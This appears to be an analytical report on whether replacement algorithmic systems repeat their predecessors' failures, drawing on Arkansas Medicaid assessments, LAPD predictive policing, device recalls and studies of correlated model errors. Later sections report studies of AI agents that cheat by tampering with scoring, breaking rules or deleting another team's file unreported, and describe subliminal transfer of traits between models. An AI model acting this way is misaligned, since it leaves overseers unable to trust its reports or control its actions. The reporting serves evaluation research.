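Much of the writing about lock-in assumes that leaving is good, but one reason to stay with a known supplier is that its faults may already be on record, while a new supplier's have yet to be found. Migration also creates errors. Michigan's unemployment fraud system made false accusations partly because it couldn't convert data from older computers. Even Horizon gives some support for staying, because the judge in *Bates v Post Office* found that the original version was not remotely robust but accepted that the one in use from 2017 was much better.

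Suppose the benefits office could repair its old system for $400,000, with the same 60% chance of removing the cause as a move. The repair would prevent an expected $300,000 of harm a year and pay for itself in 16 months, compared with four years for the move. Over five years, the move would gain an expected $500,000 after costs. The repair would gain more than that if its chance of success is above 36%, so the office should stay unless it has good reason to think the repair will fail.

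The argument for staying with a known supplier is strongest when the cause of the failure lies in the buyer's own data, settings or procedures, since the buyer would take these to a new supplier anyway. It is much weaker when the cause is the supplier's conduct, because having that conduct on record doesn't make it less likely to happen again. According to the Berkeley board, Flock reactivated a camera in Eugene, Oregon, that police had ordered shut down, and the police learned of this from a member of the public.

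A repair also has to address the right fault. The Los Angeles police are renegotiating with Flock for better privacy terms, Fortune reported. But they made 161 traffic stops of vehicles that Flock's system had wrongly flagged as stolen, according to a 404 Media investigation that Central Current cites. Better privacy terms would not prevent such misreads. Before agreeing to stay, the city should ask Flock to show that misreads have become rarer, and keep the right to leave if they haven't.

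## Evidence that replacements repeat earlier failures

The benefits office has been assuming a 40% chance that a cause of its old system's failure will survive into the successor. That figure is a guess, and the office would do better to base its estimate on how often real successors have failed in the same way as their predecessors. The evidence consists of a handful of well-reported cases, most of them incomplete, and one good set of figures from medical devices.

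### What would count as a repeat

To prove that a successor repeated its predecessor's failure, an investigator has to show a known cause of the old failure, the same cause in the successor or its setting, and similar harm that resulted from it. Suppose the office's new model falsely accuses 3,500 people in its first year. The total resembles the old one, but the accusations might come from a new fault, such as a program that mixes up people with the same surname. If the investigator finds in the files that 1,500 of the claims looked wrong only because of averaged incomes, the office has proof that the old failure came back.

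If the cause is unknown, two bad systems in a row may only mean that the organisation is bad at buying software. A cause that is present but does no harm is a managed risk, as when the records still contain averaged incomes but clerks ring the claimant before acting on them.

A general claim that replacements tend to repeat old failures needs to meet this demanding standard of proof. Nobody should wait for that proof before fixing a fault they can see, because people who lose their benefits twice won't care much whether both losses had the same cause.

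### Arkansas changes its assessment

The best-documented replacement is in Arkansas. In 2018 a court barred the state's home-care formula because the state had not given proper notice of it. The formula used answers from ArPath, an assessment carried out by state nurses. In January 2019 the state replaced ArPath with the Arkansas Independent Assessment, or ARIA. ARIA was developed from a tool used in Minnesota and has up to about 400 questions, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Nurses from Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, question people at home, and an algorithm uses the answers to assign each person a tier that determines eligibility, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas in *Elder v. Gillespie* (2021).

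The state used ARIA for ARChoices, the home-care programme that had used the formula, and for a second programme that paid for assisted living. Up to 1,200 people in the second programme lived in facilities that helped them with daily tasks. In December 2018 Mark White, the official who had asked legislators to let the formula return, assured them that anyone eligible for ARChoices "will be eligible for ARChoices after this reform is made".

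By the end of May, Optum's assessments had found 31% of people ineligible for home care (951 of 3,047) and 44% ineligible for assisted living (146 of 331). Many of these people were already in the programmes.

| Group | Share the tool found ineligible by the end of May 2019 | Share the state denied, later in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Home care, already enrolled | 27% | 17% of 2,431 |
| Home care, new applicants | 37% | 33% of 1,207 |
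| Assisted living, already enrolled | 47% of 165 | 15% of 392 |
| Assisted living, new applicants | 41% of 166 | 21% of 214 |

The first column comes from the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette and the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019), and the second from Arkansas Business' *As Medicaid Denials Surge, Some Question Optum Assessments*. The department could easily have checked White's assurance. If 27% of the people already enrolled were going to fail, reassessing ten of them at random would have given the department a 96% chance of finding at least one who failed.

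White may still have believed it, because the written criteria for physical need had not changed. To qualify, a person had to need extensive help with eating, using the toilet or moving from place to place, or limited help with two of these. But ARIA sorted people into those categories differently. The test for dementia did change. Under ArPath, someone with at least moderate cognitive impairment could qualify. ARIA also required a diagnosis and a history of behaviour such as aggression or putting oneself in danger, so a person with severe memory loss but no history of such behaviour could qualify under ArPath but not under ARIA.

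The scoring could also exclude people from assisted living for being too ill. It classed residents as needing a nursing home if a nurse checked their blood pressure or blood glucose every day. One owner said this had disqualified four residents, although staff at the facilities were already doing the checks.

None of this proves that the tool was wrong about most people. ArPath may have qualified too many people, and some people's health may have improved. Neither newspaper reported how many people ArPath disqualified in an ordinary year, for comparison. The facility owners who complained were losing income, but they had a reasonable point that Optum's nurses did not know the residents, who often play down their disabilities.

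The better evidence of error is that many of the findings were later reversed. Arkansas Business reported that reviews found nearly 150 people eligible after the state had denied them benefits. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer from the earlier case, said that a second assessment had contradicted the first in at least three or four cases, and that some assessors had apparently spent little time on the job. The table also suggests that many findings changed. Its later percentages come to about 810 home-care denials, fewer than the 951 people the tool had found ineligible by May, even though the state had assessed almost 600 more people since May. The total could fall only if some earlier cases were no longer counted. The reversals would explain much of the drop, and the state may also have counted the tool's findings in May and its own final decisions later.

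### What the two Arkansas failures have in common

The first dispute was about how many hours of care people received and whether the state had properly announced the formula. The second was about whether people could stay in the programme. The second counts as a repeat only if the two disputes shared a cause, and there are three possible shared causes.

Rigid scoring is one failure that the replacement may have repeated. Both the old formula and ARIA put people into tiers according to their answers to a long questionnaire. State nurses had no power to move anyone between the old formula's tiers, but officials said that department nurses would make the final decision on eligibility under ARIA. If those nurses usually accepted ARIA's result, the scoring remained rigid in practice, but the published figures don't show how often they overruled it.

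Poor notice is another repeated failure. On 15 March 2019 the state told a woman named Elder, who had received home care since 2015, that her benefits would end on 25 March. KHOZ, a local radio station, reported from court documents that the department received her appeal by the deadline and still ended her care that day. It restored her benefits on 26 May, three days after she sued. In December 2022 a federal appeals court let three beneficiaries pursue claims of inadequate notice and appeals, according to Health Law Weekly's *Eighth Circuit Allows Medicaid Beneficiaries’ Action Against Arkansas Officials over Benefit Reductions* (2022). The ruling didn't decide whether the claims were true. The fault also differs slightly from the one in 2018, when the state failed to tell the public about a rule. This time it allegedly failed to give individuals enough warning and a working appeal.

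The public saw the new rules before they took effect, which was an improvement. But the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that consultants for the state's nursing home association had exchanged drafts with officials for months before home-care agencies saw them in October 2018. Nursing homes compete with home care for the same elderly people.

The most convincing candidate for a shared cause is the way the state made the change. Both times, it applied a new scoring method to people already receiving care after telling them or their legislators that little would change. In 2016, a letter promised recipients the same services as before, but the formula cut hours for 47% of them by Legal Aid's count. In 2019, the tool found 27% of enrolled people ineligible after White's assurance. If the cause was the department's failure to find out who would lose care before switching, another vendor's questionnaire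 would not have removed it.

On this reading, Arkansas comes close to meeting the standard. The harm is similar and well documented, and in both episodes the department clearly made promises first and found out the results later. The cause is less certain because it is inferred from public statements and results. An investigation would have to establish what tests the department ran before each change and what it knew when it made its promises.

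### A third system for personal care

The state also uses ARIA to decide who gets personal care, a separate Medicaid programme that pays for help with tasks such as bathing and dressing. *Updates to the Personal Care and Arkansas Independent Assessment Provider Manuals* (Hill, 2025) proposed dropping the tool for that programme from 1 April 2026. Registered nurses working for the care providers would assess people instead. The state expected the full package of changes to save about $6.2 million a year.

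The rule missed its date, and on 13 April the register in the Arkansas Secretary of State's *Arkansas Administrative Rules* still had no final version. In June the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Notice of Rule Making* proposed a new date of 1 September and a different design. Optum would first search a person's past medical claims for a condition that explains the need for help, and a provider's nurse would then do the assessment. ARIA would stay in use for home care under ARChoices and for assisted living. On 22 November the Arkansas Department of Human Services (2026) still listed two rounds of public comment and no final rule, so it is unclear whether the change took effect.

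The proposal would partly undo an earlier repair. Paula Stone, a deputy director at the department, told Arkansas Business in 2019 that the state had wanted an independent assessor because providers were deciding which services people received, and could earn more by offering more. Under the new rule, nurses would once again assess their own employers' customers. The state would keep some protections, including a standard form, advance approval and a monthly limit of 64 hours for adults. But Optum would confirm only that a person has a relevant condition, not how much help the person needs, so a provider could still gain by exaggerating that need up to the limit.

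A successor can bring back a fault from two systems ago because the people managing the replacement naturally focus on the most recent failure, and those who remember the earlier one may have left.

### Los Angeles after LASER and PredPol

The Los Angeles police used two predictive systems, and critics say that what followed them has the same flaws. The department began developing LASER in 2009 with nearly $1 million in federal grants. LASER identified areas for extra attention and people for officers to monitor, whom it labelled chronic offenders. PredPol, in use from 2011, used ten years of records to forecast where crimes such as burglary and car theft would happen over the next 12 hours.

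Critics argued that both systems learned from biased policing and then reinforced the loop that MITRE describes, in which more patrols produce more crime records. That is a plausible cause, but Los Angeles did not have the data to confirm it. In March 2019 the department's inspector general, Mark Smith, reported that the programmes' effect on crime could not be determined from its records, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. One problem was that the data on "dosage", the time officers spent in a target area, was too vague.

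Without good records of how much time officers spent in each area, nobody can tell whether burglaries fell because officers were there. Nobody can properly test for the feedback loop either, because that requires checking whether recorded crime rose where officers spent more time. The department's belief in the systems and much of the critics' case therefore remain unproven.

The department had suspended LASER in August 2018 without a public announcement. At the time of the report, it still planned to restart the programme with narrower criteria for choosing people, disclosure, a way to appeal and central oversight. Appeals would have helped people whom LASER had wrongly listed. Jamie Garcia of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition rejected reform because, in Garcia's view, the programme violated human rights. The department ended LASER later that year.

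The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) stopped using PredPol in April 2020. Police chief Michel Moore said the reason was its cost during the pandemic, while campaigners credited their protests, according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020). Moore also said that the department's crime analysts had similar tools and methods that could do the work for now. If cost was the reason, the department could drop PredPol without checking whether those tools shared its faults.

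The department's next approach was called data-informed community-focused policing. Inverse's *LAPD's new data-driven policing is just as racist as its old ways* (2021) argues that this approach took much of its groundwork from LASER, including a focus on neighbourhoods with many calls to the police. The article is openly hostile and wrongly names Palantir as PredPol's creator, so its claims need corroboration. It reports that 85% of the people in LASER's bulletins were Black or Latino, compared with less than 60% of the city's population. That gap is large enough to need explaining, but the article gives no such figure for the new approach.

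If officers record more crime simply because they are present, their own records can feed the loop directly. Calls from residents are less exposed to this, since an extra patrol car doesn't automatically produce an extra call. But calls have other biases, because some people phone the police about things their neighbours would ignore, and others never phone. If the new programme directs officers to places without keeping a list of named people, it has dropped the part of LASER that singled out individuals. A fair test would compare stops per hour of patrol, by neighbourhood and race, before and after the change. Critics have so far shown that the new programme uses a similar method, but not how much harm it does.

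### Oregon drops a child-welfare tool

Oregon's case is even harder to classify. Its Department of Human Services built a tool to help social workers decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. According to *Child-Welfare Agency Drops AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the developers trained two models on hundreds of thousands of earlier reports. One predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years, and the other predicted whether a child would be involved in a later investigation. The department decided to drop the tool at the end of June 2022. An official said staff now screened reports differently and no longer needed it.

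About a month earlier, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had found that a similar tool in Pennsylvania, which had inspired Oregon's, flagged a disproportionate number of cases involving Black children. Officials objected that the researchers had used old data and prepared it differently. The researchers repeated the work with newer data and the officials' preparation steps, and reached the same conclusion.

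That is good evidence about Pennsylvania, but the same result might not hold in Oregon, whose developers had tried to reduce bias by using two models and a finer scale (0 to 100 instead of 0 to 20). The timing suggests a connection, but Oregon didn't give bias as its reason for the change. Calling its new process a repeat or an improvement would require comparing which families the state investigated before and after June 2022.

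The Pennsylvania study has one encouraging finding for places that return to human judgement. Social workers there could overrule the algorithm, and their decisions showed significantly less racial disparity than its scores. But they could see those scores when they made their decisions, so the study can't show how they would have done without the scores.

### Successors that avoided the old failure

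Showing that a replacement avoided an earlier failure takes the same kind of evidence as showing that it repeated one. Someone has to know the original cause, remove it from the replacement and measure the harm again. The best example is the follow-up to a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a health-care algorithm that used patients' medical costs as a stand-in for their need for care. After the researchers contacted the company that made the algorithm, it ran the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million insured patients. At the same risk score, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. When the researchers and the company tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

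This is very close to a clean comparison, because the data were the same, the change addressed the cause, and the test measured the original harm. But the test was run on records, so it shows that the company could build a successor without most of the fault, not what hospitals later used or which patients got help.

GPT-5 is a publicly released example. It scored about 64% lower for sycophancy than the latest GPT-4o on OpenAI's test. OpenAI chose the test and reported the result, and the comparison left out the update OpenAI had withdrawn. Still, this is better evidence than most vendors of a replacement can offer, because OpenAI measured the old fault in both models.

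In both cases the company that made the predecessor also made the successor, so it had the old model, the data and some idea of what had gone wrong. A rival bidding for the benefits office's contract would have none of this unless the office supplied it.

### Recalled medical devices

The strongest figures on inherited failure come from American medical devices. Most devices reach the US market through a route called 510(k), in which a manufacturer gets clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already authorised, known as the predicate. The predicate may have a Class I recall, the most serious kind, which is for faults with a high probability of causing serious injury or death.

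*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined 156 devices that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those 127 (44%) had a predicate with its own Class I recall. Manufacturers had also used 104 of the 156 devices as predicates for 265 newer ones, and for 50 of the 104, at least one of the newer devices had a Class I recall.

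These percentages mean little without a comparison, since many descendants of unrecalled devices might have been recalled too. The researchers therefore matched each device that had a recalled predicate with a control that was similar in selected characteristics but had no predicate with a Class I recall. Devices cleared on the basis of predicates with Class I recalls had 6.40 times the controls' risk of a later Class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40), so chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference.

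A more serious rival explanation is that some types of device are riskier than others. Suppose 12% of infusion pumps and 0.5% of thermometers have a serious recall, regardless of their predicates. If nine in ten descendants of recalled predicates are pumps and the rest are thermometers, about 10.9% of those descendants will have a recall. If one in ten of the other devices is a pump, about 1.7% of them will. The first group then has 6.6 times the risk of the second, even though no device inherited a fault from its predicate.

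Matching each device with others of the same narrow type would remove this effect. Matching by a broader category, such as pumps, would remove only part of it, because the category includes both simple and complicated machines. The manufacturer could also matter, because a company that bases a new device on its own older one may carry over poor manufacturing practices along with the design.

MedTech Dive also describes a larger study of 35,176 devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared through this route between 2003 and 2018. Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81.2% more likely than average to have a recall themselves. That is a much smaller effect than 6.40 times, but the larger study looked at recalls more generally and compared devices with the average. It also concluded more cautiously that regulators would have to weigh several factors before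 changing which predicates they allow, while Kadakia and colleagues called for safeguards.

Together, the two studies make it likely that a recalled predicate is a warning sign, but they count recalls without tracing their causes. A pump might be recalled because its battery failed, and its descendant because of a software error. Buyers could then have learned something about the second pump from the first one's recall, but the second would not have repeated the first one's failure. Also, 54 of the 104 recalled devices that served as predicates had no descendant with a Class I recall.

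The parallel with AI is also loose because a 510(k) device gets to market by resembling its predecessor, while an AI system may be replaced by a different product or a team of clerks. The comparison fits best when a vendor sells an update of its withdrawn model, and worst when an organisation changes the target, the data and the procedure all at once. Researchers can also look up device recalls in official records, but most AI failures leave no such record.

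The benefits office also cannot multiply its 40% by 6.4, which would give 256%. The device figure is the ratio of the risk for similar successors to the risk for unrelated ones. If 1% of unrelated successors had a certain fault, the risk for similar ones would be 6.4%, but if 10% had it, the risk would be 64%. The percentage for unrelated successors is missing for AI systems.

### Does haste make a repeat more likely?

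None of these cases or studies compares rushed replacements with unhurried ones. The belief that haste causes repeated failures is based on the sensible argument that people in a hurry test less, and on examples that don't all support it.

A shortage of time can't fully explain what happened in Arkansas. The new assessment began months after the court's ban, which had left more than 1,800 people on a waiting list for care, but the state had hired Optum in 2017, before the ban, after a legislative task force recommended independent assessments. The state said it extended Optum's tool to home care because it already used the tool for people with mental illness or developmental disabilities. The company that supplied ArPath's software also no longer wanted to provide the service. The department had well over a year to try the new tool on home-care recipients, but it seems to have had no check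 on who would lose care.

A simple comparison of fast and slow replacements could also mislead. Organisations hurry most when the task is urgent, and faults may do the most harm in urgent tasks, such as care for disabled people. Fast replacements would then have worse records even if speed itself did no damage. A useful study would compare replacements for similar tasks and record how long each organisation spent on evaluation. Someone who didn't know those times would judge whether the cause of the earlier failure remained. The study would also have to run long enough for harm to appear, and it is too early to judge the cities that left Flock for Axon this year.

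Selective reporting also distorts the evidence, because a second scandal at the same agency is more newsworthy than a benefits office that pays people correctly. Suppose organisations replace 1,000 AI systems and 10% of the replacements repeat the old failure. If journalists report half of the 100 repeats but only 1% of the 900 replacements that avoid it, a researcher who collects the published cases will find 50 repeats and nine replacements that avoided the old failure. The researcher might then conclude that about 85% of replacements repeat the old failure.

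The opposite error is to count every unreported case as a success, which would make replacements seem safer than they are. Some of these cases will involve harm that no one has noticed, as the benefits office's own model did until the newspaper looked into it.

A better approach is to choose the cases before knowing how they turned out. The US government's inventory of AI uses for 2025 includes about 320 that agencies had retired. Researchers could randomly select 50 that got past a pilot, then find out what took over each task and whether the old fault remained. If it remained in ten of the 50, the estimate would be 20%, with a margin of error from about 11% to 33%. That range is wide, but the benefits office could use it in its calculation with more confidence than a made-up 40%.

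## Why another vendor's model may fail on the same cases

The benefits office can run its old model and a possible replacement on the same claims to see which ones each gets wrong. Even a good estimate of how often replacements repeat old faults wouldn't identify those claims. Suppose the office collects 2,000 saved claims whose correct outcomes it now knows, deliberately including a larger share of difficult claims than it would see in an ordinary week. The old model gets 200 wrong and a rival vendor's model gets 160 wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to 8%.

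These totals don't show whether the models fail on the same claims. If their errors are independent, the new model is no more likely to fail on a claim the old model got wrong than on any other claim. It would then get 8% of the old model's 200 failures wrong, or about 16 claims. If both models fail on many more than 16, their errors are correlated. An overlap of 100 claims, for example, would be far too large to be luck.

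| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 1,740 | 60 | 1,800 |
| Old model wrong | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 1,840 | 160 | 2,000 |

The new model fails on half of the claims the old model got wrong, but on only 60 of the other 1,800, or 3.3%. It is therefore 15 times as likely to fail on one of the old model's failures as on any other claim. The vendor can still truthfully say that its model makes 20% fewer errors than the old one.

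Correlated errors also make it risky to use one model to check another. The two models agree on 1,840 claims, and both are wrong on 100 (5.4%) of them. If their errors were independent, fewer than 1% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. An office that tested the new model by comparing its decisions with the old one's would count all 100 shared mistakes as successes.

### Programs written separately

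In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program to the same specification, all the programs run at once, and the system uses the majority's answer. Software engineers once hoped that the programs' errors would be independent. If three programs each fail in one of every 1,000 cases and their errors are independent, two or more will fail together in about three cases per million.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working separately, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of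 the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests, and eight failed together in two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independent errors would have produced about 127 joint failures, roughly a tenth of the actual number.

A shared teacher can't explain this, since the common faults the researchers had analysed by then involved programs from both universities. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the lines from one point to the other two form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that the mistakes that survive testing may be the ones people typically make.

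Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents, which write and test programs largely by themselves. The 69 attempts combined five agent systems with 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 passed the 200 tests. Of these, 27 never failed in a million further tests. At least two of the other 21 programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected if their errors had been independent.

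The main cause was one geometry mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs checked the size of the circle that passes through all three. If the points are nearly in a line, that circle is huge, although a much smaller one would contain them. In 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, both programs failed on exactly the same tests. A buyer who replaced one program in such a pair with the other would still have had failures on all of those tests.

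This is one small task with a precise specification, which a benefits claim rarely has. It still shows that different companies' products can share a mistake that nobody deliberately passed between them.

### Wrong answers that language models share

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) directly compared more than 350 language models, using answers from two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. For each pair of models, they took the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

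One leaderboard covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random picks. On the other leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random picks. Models from the same company agreed more than others did. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for shared companies and, where they had the information, shared designs. Choosing among the best products may therefore not help a buyer avoid the old model's mistakes.

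The benefits office can't put the 60% straight into its table, because the figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. The office's models only decide whether a claim is suspicious, so two models that are both wrong about a claim must have given the same answer. They would score 100% on this measure even if their errors were independent. The result is better evidence that models' mistakes have something in common than of how many old failures a successor will repeat.

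The résumé task is closer to the office's problem because it shows the effect on people. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm chose a language model at random, used it to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each firm had ranked applicants at random. Some of the rejected applicants were surely unsuitable, and even perfect models would agree to reject them. But an applicant whom one model underrates gets much less help from applying to other firms than the number of firms suggests.

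The same study found that each language model used to mark other models' answers overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The benefits office should therefore not let a language model decide which of the 2,000 claims the replacement system got right.

### Hard cases and shared blind spots

Two models can fail on the same cases just because those cases are hard. Suppose 200 of the office's 2,000 claims are hard, and the old model gets 150 of them wrong and the new one 130. On the 1,800 easier claims, the old model makes 50 errors and the new one 30. If the models' errors are independent within each group, both models will still get about 98 of the hard claims and one of the easier ones wrong. That is almost exactly the overlap of 100 in the table, even though the models have nothing in common except the claims.

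Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this idea to the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. They borrowed a method from educational testing, in which a student's chance of answering correctly depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. They also modeled each answer option separately to account for unusually tempting wrong options. Once they allowed for difficulty, much of the excess correlation disappeared. For some pairs of models, it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

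Their second experiment complicates that result. Nobody knows in advance how hard a question is, so the method estimates difficulty from the models' own mistakes. When the researchers included only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated because the method rated any question that most of them missed as hard. As the researchers added other companies' models, some of which could answer those questions, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any amount of agreement. For the leaderboard with 71 models, they can't say whether the models share blind spots or the questions are just hard. On the other leaderboard, they found two clusters that matched the models' origins better than their strengths, so at least some of that correlation is real.

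The choice of baseline matters in other studies too. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 means that the errors rise and fall together perfectly. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who know nothing about the events, one always answering 40% and the other always 60%, would therefore have errors with a correlation of 1. The 0.77 correlation alone doesn't show that these models share a bias.

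A mistake in the answer key would also look like a shared blind spot. If the office's file wrongly records an honest claim as fraud, every good model will appear to fail on it, and better models will do so more reliably. Such mistakes could explain some, but probably not most, of the agreement among accurate models on the leaderboards.

What the office should buy depends heavily on why the 100 claims are hard. If they are hard because the income records are misleading, a third vendor's model will probably fail on them too, and the office should spend its money on better records. If they are hard only for models built in a certain way, a different kind of model may get them right. The explanation makes no difference to the claimants. Knight and Leveson wrote that operationally "it does not matter why programs fail on the same input", only that they do.

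To investigate this, the office can give the 100 claims to experienced clerks who haven't seen either model's answer. If the clerks get a claim right from the same information that the models had, the models probably share a weakness. If the clerks get it right only after ringing the employer, the fault is in the records. If they conclude that the recorded outcome was wrong, the office should remove the claim from the test or correct its answer. Trying more vendors is a weaker check, because their products may be as alike as OpenAI's models were in the experiment by Jo and colleagues. If four similar products all failed on the same claims, the office could wrongly conclude that nothing on the market could handle them.

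### How a fault reaches another vendor's model

A buyer can sometimes tell before testing that a replacement is likely to fail on the same cases as the old model. The most obvious cause is shared training data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses a case in which a small group of qualified people happens to be missing from a training sample. Every model trained on that sample may then reject them, however accurate it is overall.

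For example, suppose one claimant in 1,000 lives partly on book royalties, which look suspicious to anyone who hasn't seen them before. A random sample of 1,000 old claims has a 37% chance of including no such person. If two vendors train on the same sample, there is the same 37% chance that neither model was trained on an honest claim with royalties. If each vendor has its own sample, the chance falls to 13.5%. Training another model on the same claims with a different random start won't help, but tripling the shared sample cuts the chance of missing the group from 37% to 5%.

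The benefits office could easily create this problem by giving both vendors the same old investigation files. Those files mostly cover claims that somebody already thought suspicious, so the new vendor should at least add the random sample of unflagged claims that the office saved.

Two products can also run on the same model. Many companies sell software built on another company's language model, and a buyer may not know which one. Kim and colleagues found that Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the roughly 3,000 questions that both got wrong, so their answers differed on only about four. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the models. The figure doesn't prove a connection, but it is very hard to explain without one.

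In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) asked small models from four families to choose between a true and a false answer, and recorded whether each was right. The correlation between errors was 0.68 when they ran the same model twice and 0.40 for models from different families. Errors were therefore less correlated across families, but still far from independent. The office's two models score 0.52 on the same measure. The questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which probably makes models look more alike than they would on ordinary work.

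Begin and colleagues also compared versions of the same model before and after preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers that raters prefer. For one small model, the correlation between repeated runs rose from 0.56 to 0.80. This training is common across the industry, but the experiment compared only runs of the same model, so it doesn't show that preference training makes rival companies' models more alike.

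A successor can also learn directly from its predecessor's outputs, a process called distillation. This is a cheap way to copy abilities, but it can copy mistakes just as well, even between dissimilar models, because the mistakes are in the training examples. The office should therefore keep the old model's false accusations out of the new vendor's training data.

A model can also pick up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated output, depending on the two models' origins. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues called this subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy named owls about 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the training data never mentioned animals. In a similar experiment, a model that had learned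 harmful behaviour passed some of it on through numbers, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect appeared when both models started from the same base model, or from closely matched ones, and generally not when they came from different families. A vendor that trained an unrelated model on the old one's outputs would therefore have little reason to worry about hidden signals, but would still have to remove the visible mistakes. If both products are built on the same base model, inspecting the training examples may not be enough. The experiments fine-tuned models on large amounts of another model's output, so they aren't evidence that a few old letters in a training set would pass on a fault.

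Finally, the buyer may carry the fault over in its own prompts or settings. If the office's prompt describes any sudden rise in income as a sign of fraud, a new language model will probably treat it as one, just as the old model did. A prompt written to fix the old model's behaviour may have the opposite effect on the new one. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, with and without instructions to solve them honestly. The strictest instructions cut the average rate of cheating, such as looking up published solutions, from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more when given the instructions.

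A buyer can ask about most of these routes before running a single claim:

- which base model the product uses, and in what version
- where the training examples and their labels came from
- whether any of them were outputs of the withdrawn model
- which prompts and settings the vendor or the buyer plans to reuse

A vendor may refuse to answer some of these questions for commercial reasons. The office could then do no more than compare the models' mistakes, as Kim and colleagues did.

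### Large differences between models

Changing models can still help, because some models fail far less often than others. In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety, published results on how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. One agent that had to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

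| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The last figure comes from Faisal and the others from Gray Swan. The seven models that cheated least were all from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the vendor matters. But cheating rates also vary widely among Google's models. A buyer who had trouble with Gemini 3.8 Flash could remove most of it by moving to Gemini 4 Neon, without changing vendor.

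Differences this large limit how many old failures can return, because a successor can't repeat more failures than it has. In the office's test, the new model made 160 errors and the old one 200, so up to 80% of the old failures could have come back, and half of them did. If a buyer replaced a model that cheated in 62.8% of runs with one that cheated in 0.8% of the same runs, no more than about 1.3% of the old failures could return. Correlated errors are therefore most worrying when the new model is only slightly better than the old one.

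The agents that repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment also differed. None of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex in the final test failed, while each of the other four agent systems produced at least one faulty program. The mistake with the circle was common, but a buyer could avoid it by choosing the right product.

A low cheating rate on one test may not carry over to another. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran cybersecurity tests on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that later did best in Gray Swan's ranking. It counted any action that went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five did so. In the tests by Kouremetis, 21 of the 22 models cheated when nobody had told them not to. These findings don't contradict Gray Swan's, because the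 tasks were different and a model that cheats in only one of 100 runs still counts as having cheated.

A failure rate is useful to the benefits office only if it measures the failure the office wants to avoid. An agent that almost never tampers with its scoring could still mistake a seasonal worker's averaged income for a steady wage. The office could use Gray Swan's figures to rule out products if it planned to let an agent work on claims unsupervised. But to choose a fraud detector, it needs each model's error rate on claims like the 200 on which the old one failed.

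## Testing whether the old failure is gone

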